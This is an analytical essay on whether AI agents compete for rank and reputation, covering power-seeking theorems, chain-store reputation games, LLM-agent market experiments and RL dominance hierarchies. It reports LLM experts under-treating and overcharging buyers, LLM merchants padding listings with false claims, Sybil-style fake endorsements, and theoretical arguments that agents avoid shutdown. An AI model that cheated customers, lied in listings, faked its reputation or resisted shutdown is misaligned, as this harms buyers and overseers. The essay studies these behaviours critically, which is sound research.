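The experiments are weak evidence about competition between equals. The human agent could never adapt to the AI agent, so it was bound to do badly wherever the AI agent had many options. The correlations also concern the value of positions, not how often the agents obstructed each other. Harris called the results existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, a small selection from hundreds of experiments. Neither agent had a rank. The AI agent could trap its rival because of where it stood, just as the clerk could decide which days the surgeons worked, but no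 third party treated it better for having that power.

### What turns power into status

Rank affects an agent's power only if others treat the agent differently because of it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the operator awards ties to whichever agent ranks higher on a leaderboard. Being first is then worth about 67 hours and being second about 33, so an agent should be willing to spend up to 33 hours on being first. If the operator instead splits the hours after a tie, neither agent has a reason to spend hours on its rank, even if the leaderboard stays the same.

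High rank improves an agent's options only if others act on it. Suppose an agent's goal is unknown, and each outcome's value to it is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Three partners each offer a different outcome, but only to the highest-ranked agent, and every other agent has to accept a fourth. High rank then raises the average value of the best available outcome from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 1/4. If the partners follow this rule only 40% of the time and otherwise give everyone the fourth outcome, the gain is 0.4 × 1/4, or 0.1. If they ignore rank, there is no gain.

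None of the theorems about power shows that other agents go by rank, because that depends on the agents themselves. They may have good reason to, for instance if checking a leaderboard takes less effort than testing every seller. Or they may ignore the leaderboard because they have a better source of information.

### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad's main objection is that a means can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help him with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity, one would have to show that they would pursue power no matter how much this harmed others, which the theorems don't do.

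Thorstad also doubts that future systems would pursue their instructions so blindly. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of how it would act, and Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on GPT-4o's answer.

This objection is weaker when applied to competition for rank. An agent can buy a badge or polish its demonstrations without harming anyone much, so moral scruples are less likely to stop it. Thorstad accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power in ordinary ways. Scruples would still limit how an agent competes, since it may be willing to work for the top place but not to sabotage its rivals.

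Another objection concerns how the theorem counts options. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about it. If one answers that a sensible agent would see all this sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states is also poor evidence that agents would avoid shutdown. The same applies to rank, since a seller whose badge attracts ten buyers with identical orders hasn't gained ten different options.

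*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power in ways that avoid some of this difficulty. Under one definition, a choice gives more power than another if it keeps everything the other makes possible and adds something. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the option that gives more power, and this can be shown without counting the states each choice leads to. Staying alive usually gives more power than dying, since a living agent can still do nothing and so get whatever would have happened after its death. Entering Dreamland doesn't give more power than staying out, because an agent that enters gives up everything outside.

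In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a different problem, which is that very few means are convergent if one assumes little about what an agent wants. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, lists the three that Gallow accepts: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Neither power nor rank is among them. Gallow adds that one can make power useful by definition, for example by defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, but that this makes the claim uninteresting.

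Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. If a choice improves an agent's prospects whatever it wants, an agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will accept some small risk for that improvement. But he also proves that no convergent goal can order all of an agent's options. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so which option is better depends on what the agent wants.

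Rank usually involves such a trade-off. An agent that spends 20 hours of computing time to reach the top place can no longer use those hours for anything else, whereas an agent that is simply given the place loses nothing, since it could give away the extra hours that come with it. The theorems alone don't determine whether the first agent should have spent its hours. The contest calculations in the economic models could determine this only because they assumed that every agent wanted computing time.

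According to Gallow, even an agent that wants to keep its options open may lose some by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents left to interact with. This point is stronger for status, because an agent that removes or silences the others also loses the people who gave it better treatment.

Both philosophers also object to reasoning from goals picked at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Designers choose and test the goals of their systems, so the share of all possible goals that favour power may be weak evidence about the systems they build. Tarsney replies that if a tendency follows from most goals, it is at least hard to be confident before an agent's release that training has removed it, though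 he is unsure how hard this will be.

A more direct answer for rank doesn't involve random goals. Suppose a company builds an agent to sell its products, and the agent wants exactly what the company intended. If buyers choose sellers by their position on a leaderboard, the agent still has a reason to compete for position. Aligning the agent better with the company wouldn't remove this reason and might strengthen it.

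### Optimal agents and trained agents

The theorems describe optimal agents, which always take the best action for their goal. Harris also computed optimal behaviour directly for each reward function. Real systems learn from a limited amount of training and may not have a goal in this sense. Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's post that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying what a trained system wants. In his view, rewards change the system's internal workings during training, and the system doesn't necessarily end up pursuing reward.

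Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered a partial answer in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that a trained agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Many goals usually fit, and under further simplifying assumptions, most of them would still lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But this answer still assumes that the agent has a goal and pursues it competently.

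Training could also select for agents that compete for rank without reasoning about its benefits, and such an agent might keep competing out of habit after rank no longer benefited it. The theorems are therefore a better guide to whether an agent has a reason to seek rank than to how long it will keep seeking it.

### When rank is a convergent means

Rank is useful to agents with many different goals when others favour higher-ranked agents, the benefits they give serve many purposes, and there is no easier way to get them. Such benefits could include computing time, customers and access to data. Agents may compete for rank even when their goals don't conflict. Two agents trying to cure different diseases would compete for the top place if only the top agent got a laboratory.

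Agents that share a goal have much less reason to compete. If two agents want to cure the same disease and don't mind which of them does it, the better researcher should have the laboratory, and the other has no reason to want it. They may still compete if the weaker researcher wrongly believes it is the better one. Agents also have little reason to compete if a lottery assigns the laboratory or there are enough laboratories for everyone.

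An agent with no rivals, such as the only seller on a platform, already has the top rank and doesn't need to compete for it, but it may still need a good reputation to attract buyers. If an agent is entirely alone, like Bostrom's superintelligence outside any social world, rank is useless to it.

Very powerful agents may also have little use for rank, even while other agents exist. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates only as long as this brings it more than taking what it wants by force or other means. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent with that much power wouldn't need anyone's favour. Strategic competition for status is therefore most likely among agents that depend on the choices of others, as most AI agents that have to find customers or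 partners do today.

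## Reputation in a repeated game and in markets of LLM agents

An agent that depends on the choices of others can try to change what they expect of it. In 1982, two pairs of economists showed that an agent can therefore be rational to fight for a reputation it doesn't value in itself. Their example was a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another.

### The chain-store game

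The economist Reinhard Selten devised the game. A chain has a shop in each of several towns, and in each town in turn a potential entrant decides whether to open a rival shop. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets a, which is more than 1. If the entrant opens a shop, the chain can either share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the entrant b, between 0 and 1, or start a price war, which gives the chain −1 and the entrant b − 1. If the chance of a price war is q, entering is worth b − q on average, so the entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out when q equals b.

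Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the chain can't frighten off later entrants by fighting the first few. In the last town, nobody is left to frighten, so the chain shares the market and the last entrant comes in whatever happened before. A fight in the second-last town therefore achieves nothing, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights and every entrant comes in. One would expect the chain to fight early on, and Selten himself found the result implausible and called it a paradox.

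Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by assuming that entrants see a small chance p that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. An ordinary chain, which loses by fighting, can then profit from being mistaken for a strong one.

With one entrant left, an ordinary chain gives in, so the chance of a fight is p and the entrant stays out if p is greater than b. With two left, an ordinary chain may fight in order to impress the last entrant. It can't do so every time, because a fight would then reveal nothing about the chain and the last entrant would come in anyway. Nor can it always give in, because a fight would then prove that the chain was strong, and an ordinary chain would want to fight after all. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last entrant's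 belief to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight must then be p/b. The second-last entrant stays out if this is more than b, which means that p is more than b². Repeating the step for each earlier town gives the general rule that, with n entrants left, the next one stays out if

p > bⁿ.

If b is 0.5 and ten entrants are left, bⁿ is about 0.001, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain likes to fight is enough to keep the next entrant out. With twenty left, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

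The chain seldom has to fight in this version, because early entrants expect a price war and stay away. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), the chain does fight early entrants at a loss, because entrants differ in what they could earn elsewhere and some may enter even if they are certain to be fought. The entrants' doubt about the chain is also different, since they can't rule out that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting. Suppose each entrant could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would from a shared market, and the chance that the chain follows such a rule is about one in a thousand. A chain that always fights will then face at most four entrants, however many towns there are. If the chance is one in a billion, the limit is still only fourteen.

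### Why the incentive fades

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which b is 0.5 and the entrants initially believe there is a 10% chance that the chain is strong. Every entrant before the last three stays out. The fourth-last would still face an 80% chance of a fight, but the third-last faces only a 40% chance and enters. An ordinary chain then fights with probability one third. If it fights, the entrants' belief that it is strong rises to 25%, and the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it gives in, the last two entrants know it is ordinary and enter too.

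Fighting costs the chain the same in every town, but the benefit shrinks as fewer entrants remain. The incentive to fight also depends on how much the chain values future profits. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary chain gives in to the first entrant if it gives the next town's profit a weight below 1/(a + 1). Milgrom and Roberts conclude more generally that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it.

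Other sources of information can also weaken the incentive. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026), outside evidence about the chain's type arrives every period. Some entry may then continue however long the game lasts, even if the chain is very patient.

A chain's behavior in the last town shows whether it fights because of a drive or as a strategy. Both a chain that enjoys price wars and an ordinary chain would fight in the first town, but only the one that enjoys them fights in the last. The last town therefore serves as the test of removing the benefits, since no later entrants are left to deter. An observer who saw only the early towns could conclude that the ordinary chain loves fighting, which is what the chain wants the entrants to suspect.

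### From reputation to rank

Since many sellers can have a good reputation at once, whether they have to compete over their records depends on how buyers use them.

Suppose four sellers have ratings of 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9 stars, and 100 buyers each want one item. If the buyers choose at random among sellers rated above 4.5, each seller gets about 25 orders, and the one with 4.6 stars would gain nothing from another tenth of a star. If every buyer chooses the best-rated seller, the one with 4.9 stars gets all 100 orders and the one with 4.8 gets none, despite its excellent record.

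The ratings are the same in both cases, but in the second they are positional and give status to the top seller. Sellers therefore have a reason to spend resources on small leads, as in any other contest, and each one also gains if its rivals' ratings fall slightly. Only the buyers' rule differs between the two cases, and a platform can influence that rule by choosing whether to sort its list by rating or only exclude bad sellers.

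### Sellers that buyers fail to punish

Both the chain-store argument and the step to rank assume that others respond to an agent's record. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested markets in which both sellers and buyers were copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The sellers were experts, like mechanics who know better than the customer what is wrong with the car.

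In each market, four experts competed for four buyers. A buyer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert knew which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. The buyer got 10 if the treatment worked and nothing if it failed, but paid either way. A buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6. An expert could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), by giving the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment), or by charging the higher price for the cheap treatment (overcharging).

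Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition. Depending on the group, one sentence in the experts' prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both. A fourth group received no objective. In half of the markets, the experts kept the same labels throughout, so a buyer could recognise one that had cheated it. In the other half, the labels changed at random. Even with fixed labels, each buyer saw only its own history.

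The table shows the results without and with recognisable experts, alongside results from an earlier laboratory experiment on people. The fraud rates come from actual trades. The human incomes are only roughly comparable because human experts were also paid for staying out.

| Experts' objective | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging | Total income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 100% → 87% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 100% | 14.6 → 20.2 |
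| Own payoff | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 99% → 95% | 15.2 → 9.8 |
| Fairness | 2% → 5% | 26% → 25% | 4% → 21% | 22.2 → 21.4 |
| Total payoff | 6% → 3% | 9% → 32% | 7% → 7% | 21.7 → 21.4 |
| Human experts | 73% → 64% | 8% → 10% | 79% → 62% | 14.3 → 14.4 |

Reputation had no consistent effect, whereas the sentence about the objective changed under-treatment from nearly always to almost never. The experts also had to state in advance how they would treat every buyer, including those that went elsewhere. In these plans, experts without an objective under-treated less by about 6 percentage points and overcharged less by about 2 when buyers could recognise them. The jump in actual overcharging from 62% to 100% may therefore reflect which experts the buyers chose.

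The reported fall in income in the self-interested markets, from 15.2 without reputation to 9.8 with it, is poor evidence that reputation did harm. If an expert always gives the cheap treatment, a trade adds 8 to total income when the problem is small and subtracts 2 when it is big, whatever the price. With equal numbers of big and small problems, these markets should have earned about 10 per round without reputation and 11 with it. The difference between these figures and the reported ones suggests that buyers in the two conditions happened to have different mixes of problems.

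In single-round markets without regulation, buyers almost always stayed out unless the experts were trying to maximise the total payoff. When the market ran for 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and nearly all buyers had entered by the fourth round, though self-interested experts kept cheating them. With recognisable self-interested experts, buyers paid about 4.1 on average for a treatment that worked half the time. Their expected gain was about 0.9, less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out. They kept returning because they judged experts mostly by price and hardly used what they knew about past treatment.

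Repetition restrains an expert only if cheating loses it future customers, and here cheating lost it few. The buyers did reward rank, but they ranked experts by price. An expert with any customers typically had about three of the four, compared with about 1.5 in the human experiment. A strategic expert in such a market should compete on price and ignore its record of honesty.

The self-interested experts did roughly that, but this isn't strong evidence that they had worked out how buyers behave. They planned to cheat just as consistently in single-round markets, and from the start of the longer ones, before they could have learned how buyers would react. Experts following a chain-store strategy would have been honest in early rounds and cheated near the end. Only the experts without an objective showed any sign of this, and it was slight. When buyers could recognise them, their planned under-treatment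 rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round, or about 5 points over the game.

### Sellers that lose sales when they lie

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the missing punishment to the market. LLM merchants wrote product listings using real catalogues from 3,350 brands. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes, its rivals' current listings and its own star rating, and could add any claims to its listing. A simulator gave more sales to attractive listings and fewer to merchants with low ratings. The four models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all well behind the best models of 2026.

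Even when merchants under competitive pressure were told to list only genuine attributes, between 63% and 80% of the claims they added were false. When LLM buyers were offered the same product with an honest listing and with one padded with false claims, they chose the padded version at least about 80% of the time.

The platform in the model can't check claims, so it has to rely on complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If a simple penalty lowers a merchant's rating with every complaint, honest merchants lose sales too. In the simulations they kept only 91% of their sales under a strong penalty of this kind. Yang and colleagues instead lower the rating by

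c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, forgives the complaints that even an honest merchant would get. The factor with λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for highly rated merchants, because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice or report a false claim. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule.

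Yang and colleagues then tested whether the merchants would stop lying once lying reduced their sales. They compared four groups of 30 merchants over six rounds. The first two groups faced no penalty, but merchants in the second received a neutral note about reviewing their listings. Merchants in the third group received the same neutral note and faced the penalty. Those in the fourth faced the penalty and, after their ratings fell, received a note saying that their reputation and sales had fallen because of something they had changed, and that they should reverse the change.

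The penalty alone made almost no difference. The third group lied about as much as the second, although it was instructed to maximise long-run sales and told that sales depended on reputation. The fourth group lied much less. In the version where the note stayed in the prompt after the first fall, its share of false claims was about 57 and 62 percentage points lower than the second group's for the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two.

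### Strategy, imitation or following the prompt

Yang and colleagues conclude that the fourth group acted out of self-interest, since its merchants lied when lying had no penalty and held back when it reduced their sales. They point out that the note never mentions honesty or false claims. They also had another model classify the merchants' stated reasons. Under the penalty, 62% to 80% of these described correcting a change that had hurt the merchant's own sales.

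But the note gave merchants this reason and told them what to do about it. A merchant that was only following instructions would also have removed its latest claims and given the same explanation. When the note appeared only in rounds after a fall in ratings, merchants went back to lying once their ratings recovered, even though they could still see their earlier ratings and sales. A good long-term strategist should have remembered the earlier fall.

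The experiment has no group of merchants that receives the corrective note without first losing ratings. If such merchants also withdrew their claims, obedience to the note would be the better explanation. If they checked their ratings, saw no fall and ignored the note, a strategic effort to protect ratings would become a more plausible explanation. Researchers could also lower ratings for true claims and see whether the note made merchants drop those claims just as readily.

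Some evidence does suggest that merchants respond to consequences. In a separate comparison, merchants warned every round that false claims would lower their reputation and sales still made such claims about half the time, while those that received the note after an actual fall made them 6% to 31% of the time. Obedience to any warning can't explain this difference. But the warning was a general rule and the note was an instruction to take a specific action, so the wording may matter as much as the loss.

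Neither study shows that merchants or experts sought a good reputation because they had worked out what it would bring. The studies don't show that the agents simply imitated people either. If the experts in Erlei and Meub's markets had copied typical human behaviour, their fraud rates should have been closer to the human ones, instead of near 0% or 100% depending on the prompt. The experts may still have been playing a role, such as the selfish player of economics textbooks. That role fits their fraud rates better than it fits their prices, which usually differed from what theory predicts for such a player.

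More capable models may find reputational strategies without help. Another test showed the weakness of these merchants. Yang and colleagues told them that the platform tolerated a small complaint rate and asked them to stay just below the limit. They exceeded it, and 47% to 77% of the claims they added were false. An agent that could keep its lies within the limit would have been harder to catch.

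### False ratings and replaceable identities

An agent that understands the value of a reputation may try to get one without earning it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, which then vouch for one another. A buyer's agent sees what looks like a popular seller with many independent endorsements. Computer scientists call this tactic a Sybil attack.

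Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, looked for such behaviour in ERC-8004, a public system in which AI agents can register an identity on a blockchain and receive ratings. They studied more than 170,000 registered agents across three blockchains up to May 2026. An agent's owner can't rate it directly, but can do so from another account. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents.

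| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents left without valid feedback once these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Most registered identities were placeholders, and at most 15% on any of the three blockchains had a valid registration file with a working service. People may have created many of the fake reviewers, so the figures are evidence about the incentives, not about AI agents' goals.

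Fake ratings reduce the reward for honest work because buyers can't tell them from earned ones. They do the most damage where buyers choose only the top-rated seller. If ten sellers can each buy a hundred ratings for a few dollars at most, an honest seller may also have to buy some to stay visible, and the ranking then reflects who bought the most.

A different problem arises when agents can easily take on new identities. In the chain-store game, a chain that gives in once can never again pass for a strong one. If it could reopen under another name, entrants would have to treat it as an unknown, so it would lose less by giving in. Milgrom and Roberts suggested in 1982 that social mobility might weaken people's incentives to build reputations for honest behaviour, because it gives them fewer opportunities to use those reputations. Software that can change its name within seconds is an extreme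 case of the same problem.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice such an agent faces. The agent can keep working honestly and earn future income from its reputation, or cheat its current customers and start again under a new identity. Suppose honest work would earn it 100 over the coming year. Cheating earns 40 at once, a new identity costs 5, and the agent can earn 50 under that identity in the rest of the year. Cheating is then worth 85, so the agent stays honest. If it can rebuild its reputation faster and earn 70 under the new identity, cheating is worth 105, and the income from its old reputation is no longer enough to keep it honest.

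A better reputation gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but it also attracts more business, which gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if caught. A forfeit of 10 would lower the value of cheating in the second case from 105 to 95, and honesty would again be worth more than cheating if tying up the deposit cost less than 5. But deposits also make honest work more expensive and may lead an agent to put less effort into it.

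*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every identity to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same owner. This would reveal when an owner's agents endorse each other, and let others connect a new agent to its owner's bad record. It would also exclude agents whose owners want to remain anonymous.

Another approach gives each buyer its own ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) starts from the sellers a buyer has already paid and traces payment links to other sellers. Fake accounts with no links to this network can do little to change a seller's rating. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers with similar histories.

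Personal ratings also weaken competition for rank, because a seller may rank first with one buyer and be unknown to another, so the market has no single top place. Sellers would still compete for each buyer, but a small lead with one buyer would no longer bring in all the others.

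## Reinforcement-learning agents that form a pecking order without human data

The sellers in the reputation experiments were language models, so some of their behavior could have come from human text. Agents trained only by reinforcement learning are not trained on any text. Such an agent starts by acting more or less at random, without being shown what to do. It tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earned more.

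In an early study, *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) reported that small groups of agents trained without human data formed pecking orders much as hens do, although nobody rewarded them for rank.

### Six agents play Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two players decide at the same time whether to fight or give way. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table shows what an agent received in the experiment.

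| | Opponent gives way | Opponent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives way | 0 | −2 |
| Agent fights | 5 | −10 |

An agent does best to fight an opponent that gives way, because it gains 5 instead of 0, and to give way to one that fights, because it loses 2 instead of 10.

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents. In each episode, the program divided the six into three random pairs, and each pair played one round. An agent saw only a number that identified its opponent. It had no record of earlier rounds or of how its opponent had treated others. Each agent had its own neural network, which a standard learning algorithm called PPO updated after every 512 episodes, or about 100 meetings with each opponent.

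The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of fighting when the two met was more than 55 percentage points higher. In all 300 populations, every pair of agents settled into such a relationship. Most populations formed a linear hierarchy, in which one agent dominated the other five, the next dominated four, and so on down to one that dominated none.

### What a place in the order is worth

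Suppose first that the agents have no convention about who gives way. If an opponent fights with probability q, giving way is worth −2q on average and fighting is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q. The two are equal when q is 5/13, about 38%. If every agent fights that often, none can do better by changing its behaviour, and each averages about −0.77 per meeting. Both agents fight in about one meeting in seven.

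In a settled pair, one agent always fights and the other always gives way. The dominant agent gets 5 and the subordinate −2, an average of 1.5, and they never fight each other at the same time. An agent that dominates k of its five opponents can therefore expect

(5k − 2(5 − k))/5 = (7k − 10)/5

per meeting.

| Opponents dominated | Average reward per meeting |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
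| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

Each step up in rank is worth 1.4. Five of the six agents do better than they would without a convention, though the fifth-ranked agent gains only a little. The agent at the bottom does worse, but it can't end the convention alone, because if it starts to fight opponents that are used to winning, it gets −10 instead of −2.

In this way, a pecking order can benefit a group whose members don't care about order. Biologists make the same point about animals. According to *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, animals may fight while a hierarchy forms, but once they have established who dominates whom, they can settle conflicts without further fighting.

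Conventions other than rank could also stop the fighting. If both agents could see the same coin toss, agent A could take the prize on heads and agent B on tails. Each would then get 1.5 on average, with no permanent loser. But the agents in the experiment had no coin and no memory of whose turn it was. They could base a convention only on their opponent's number, so it had to favour the same agent every time the two met. Both agents giving way would not have lasted, because each would get 0 and could get 5 by fighting instead.

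### Recognition and the shape of the order

Training produced 248 distinct hierarchies in the 300 populations. Only 17 of them contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

That is far fewer cycles than chance would produce. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sets of relationships, and only 720 of them are lines. If a coin toss had decided each pair, only about seven of the 300 populations would have formed a line.

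The likely reason is that an agent uses the same network against every opponent. When it benefits from fighting one of them, training probably makes it somewhat more likely to fight the others too. An agent that wins early then tends to finish above several rivals, and one that loses early tends to finish below several. Biologists call similar tendencies in animals winner and loser effects. Rachum and colleagues didn't isolate this mechanism in their agents, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

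Luck appears to determine which agent ends up on top. If each of the 17 cyclic hierarchies occurred once, the other 283 populations formed linear hierarchies. Picking at random 283 times from the 720 possible linear hierarchies would give about 234 different ones, and the experiment produced 231. The agents had the same abilities, so their rank did not reflect quality, whereas a surgeon's rank can reflect skill and a seller's can reflect honesty.

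To test whether the order depended on recognition, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy, from no information to perfect information. The gaps in aggression within pairs were smaller when agents could identify their opponents less reliably.

The payoffs suggest why agents need to recognise one another to form a complete pecking order. An agent that can't tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike. The population can still divide into two agents that always fight and four that always give way, and none of the six would gain by switching. But this leaves seven of the 15 pairs without a dominant agent. The two aggressive agents keep fighting each other, and the average reward is only about 0.13.

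### New agents in old places

Rachum and colleagues then tested whether a pecking order could outlast the agents that formed it. They replaced some agents in a trained population of six with untrained ones and trained only the newcomers. Each newcomer received the number of the agent it replaced.

With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the relationships among the newcomers matched those of their predecessors at a median rate of 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The measure excludes pairs that include an experienced agent, so the experienced agents' old habits don't inflate it.

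Each experienced agent had learned only how to treat the other five numbers, not the whole order. Suppose the two had ranked second and fifth. Both give way to the newcomer with the top agent's number, so it learns that fighting works. Both fight the newcomer with the bottom agent's number, so it learns to give way. If the newcomers then behave the same way with each other, the old order returns, except perhaps in third and fourth place. Both experienced agents treat those two newcomers identically, so only chance can decide which ranks higher.

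The newcomers inherited their rank without earning it, much as sons inherit their fathers' rank in the aristocratic version of the marriage model. Others treated them well or badly because of a number that had belonged to a different agent. An operator could create inherited rank by accident, for instance by giving a new agent an old agent's account name while the other agents keep what they have learned.

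### Comparison with hens and mice

The researchers compared their populations with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens, which biologists had watched for two days. In both, individuals tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. But the researchers made the comparison by eye and left out the artificial populations whose hierarchies contained cycles.

They also compared 30 populations of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen the learning rate that made the two most alike. One would also expect this pattern in almost any nearly linear order. For example, a cycle of three neighbouring ranks out of 12 could lie in ten places. Only one of these includes the top rank, while three include a given rank in the middle.

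Older models show that different mechanisms can produce similar orders. In DomWorld, which the biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk developed to study primates, agents have no rewards and no goals. They move about and, in the simplest version, attack any agent that comes too close. Each has a score for fighting power, and its chance of winning is its share of the two agents' combined scores. The winner's score then rises and the loser's falls by

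(1 − the winner's chance of winning) × the intensity of aggression.

With the intensity set at 9, a fight between equals moves each score by 4.5, and a win by an agent with a 20% chance of winning moves each by 7.2. The winner is more likely to win its next fight, so small early differences grow.

*Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) compared DomWorld with groups of four hens. Other biologists had argued that hens must be aware of their hierarchy and actively strive to make it a line. DomWorld's agents have no awareness, yet their hierarchies were as linear as the hens', at about 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no cycles. However, the researchers had raised the intensity of aggression until the linearity matched, so the match alone proves little. The hens also differed from the model in that they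 reversed their relationships mostly early on and often retaliated at once, while reversals in DomWorld were spread over the whole run.

In DomWorld, winners become stronger by rule. Rachum and colleagues' agents started with no such rule and learned whom to fight from the payoffs. The similar results are a reason not to infer motives from a pecking order, because agents that want nothing can form one too.

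The biologist Olof Leimar's 2021 model is closer to the Chicken experiment because its agents learn from rewards. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended it to groups of eight whose members differ in fighting ability. Injuries weaken a fighter and can kill it. Most pairs settled who was dominant in their first contest. Rank in this model does carry information about ability, since higher rank correlated with better fighting ability at 0.85 to 0.89 in most cases.

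When the researchers removed all the penalties for fighting, the agents kept fighting and no hierarchy formed. The Chicken payoffs imply something similar. If mutual fighting gave each agent −1 instead of −10, an agent would do better by fighting, whatever its opponent did, so all six would fight in every meeting. A pecking order depends on fights being bad enough that the weaker or unluckier agent prefers to back down.

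How much the lower ranks fight also depends on how much is at stake. In Leimar and Bshary's model, the lowest-ranked animals fought much less when most of the group's reproduction was shared equally and the top rank won the rest, because they had little chance of winning and a fair amount to lose. Similarly, weaker agents might stop competing early if an operator split most computing time equally among all agents and let them compete for the rest.

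Leimar's animals have a trait that makes aggression rewarding in itself, and evolution sets its strength. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) found that such biases in how learners value their actions evolve readily in models of this kind. Selection can therefore create something like a drive, or at least a taste for the behaviour that leads to rank. Rachum and colleagues' Chicken agents formed a pecking order without such a trait, using only the game's rewards.

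### Later work

The experiment is limited because the researchers chose a game in which two agents do best by behaving differently, and the agents then did so. In many other situations, agents have no conflict or can share.

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) used deep Q-learning to train two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid without colliding. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Although their starting positions were symmetrical, one agent learned to go straight while the other stepped aside or waited. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

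The researchers set an ordinary navigation task, which turned out to have the structure of the game of Chicken. Many shared tasks may have the same structure, since a collision is much worse than a detour. But two agents can form only one relationship, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger group would form a linear pecking order.

Other recent work uses "hierarchy" to mean something else. In Mao and Tino (2026), *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, simulated agents inherit a score for social standing. The rules make agents with higher scores more likely to lead a group and give them more of the food it finds. Stable hierarchies appeared only when mutations between generations were large enough. The model is about how inequality persists once standing brings rewards, whereas in the Chicken experiment no agent had any standing until the others began to give way to it. *Emergence of Hierarchies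 in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calls an agent a leader if the others' actions depend more on its state than its actions depend on theirs. Such a leader has influence, but the others need not treat it any better.

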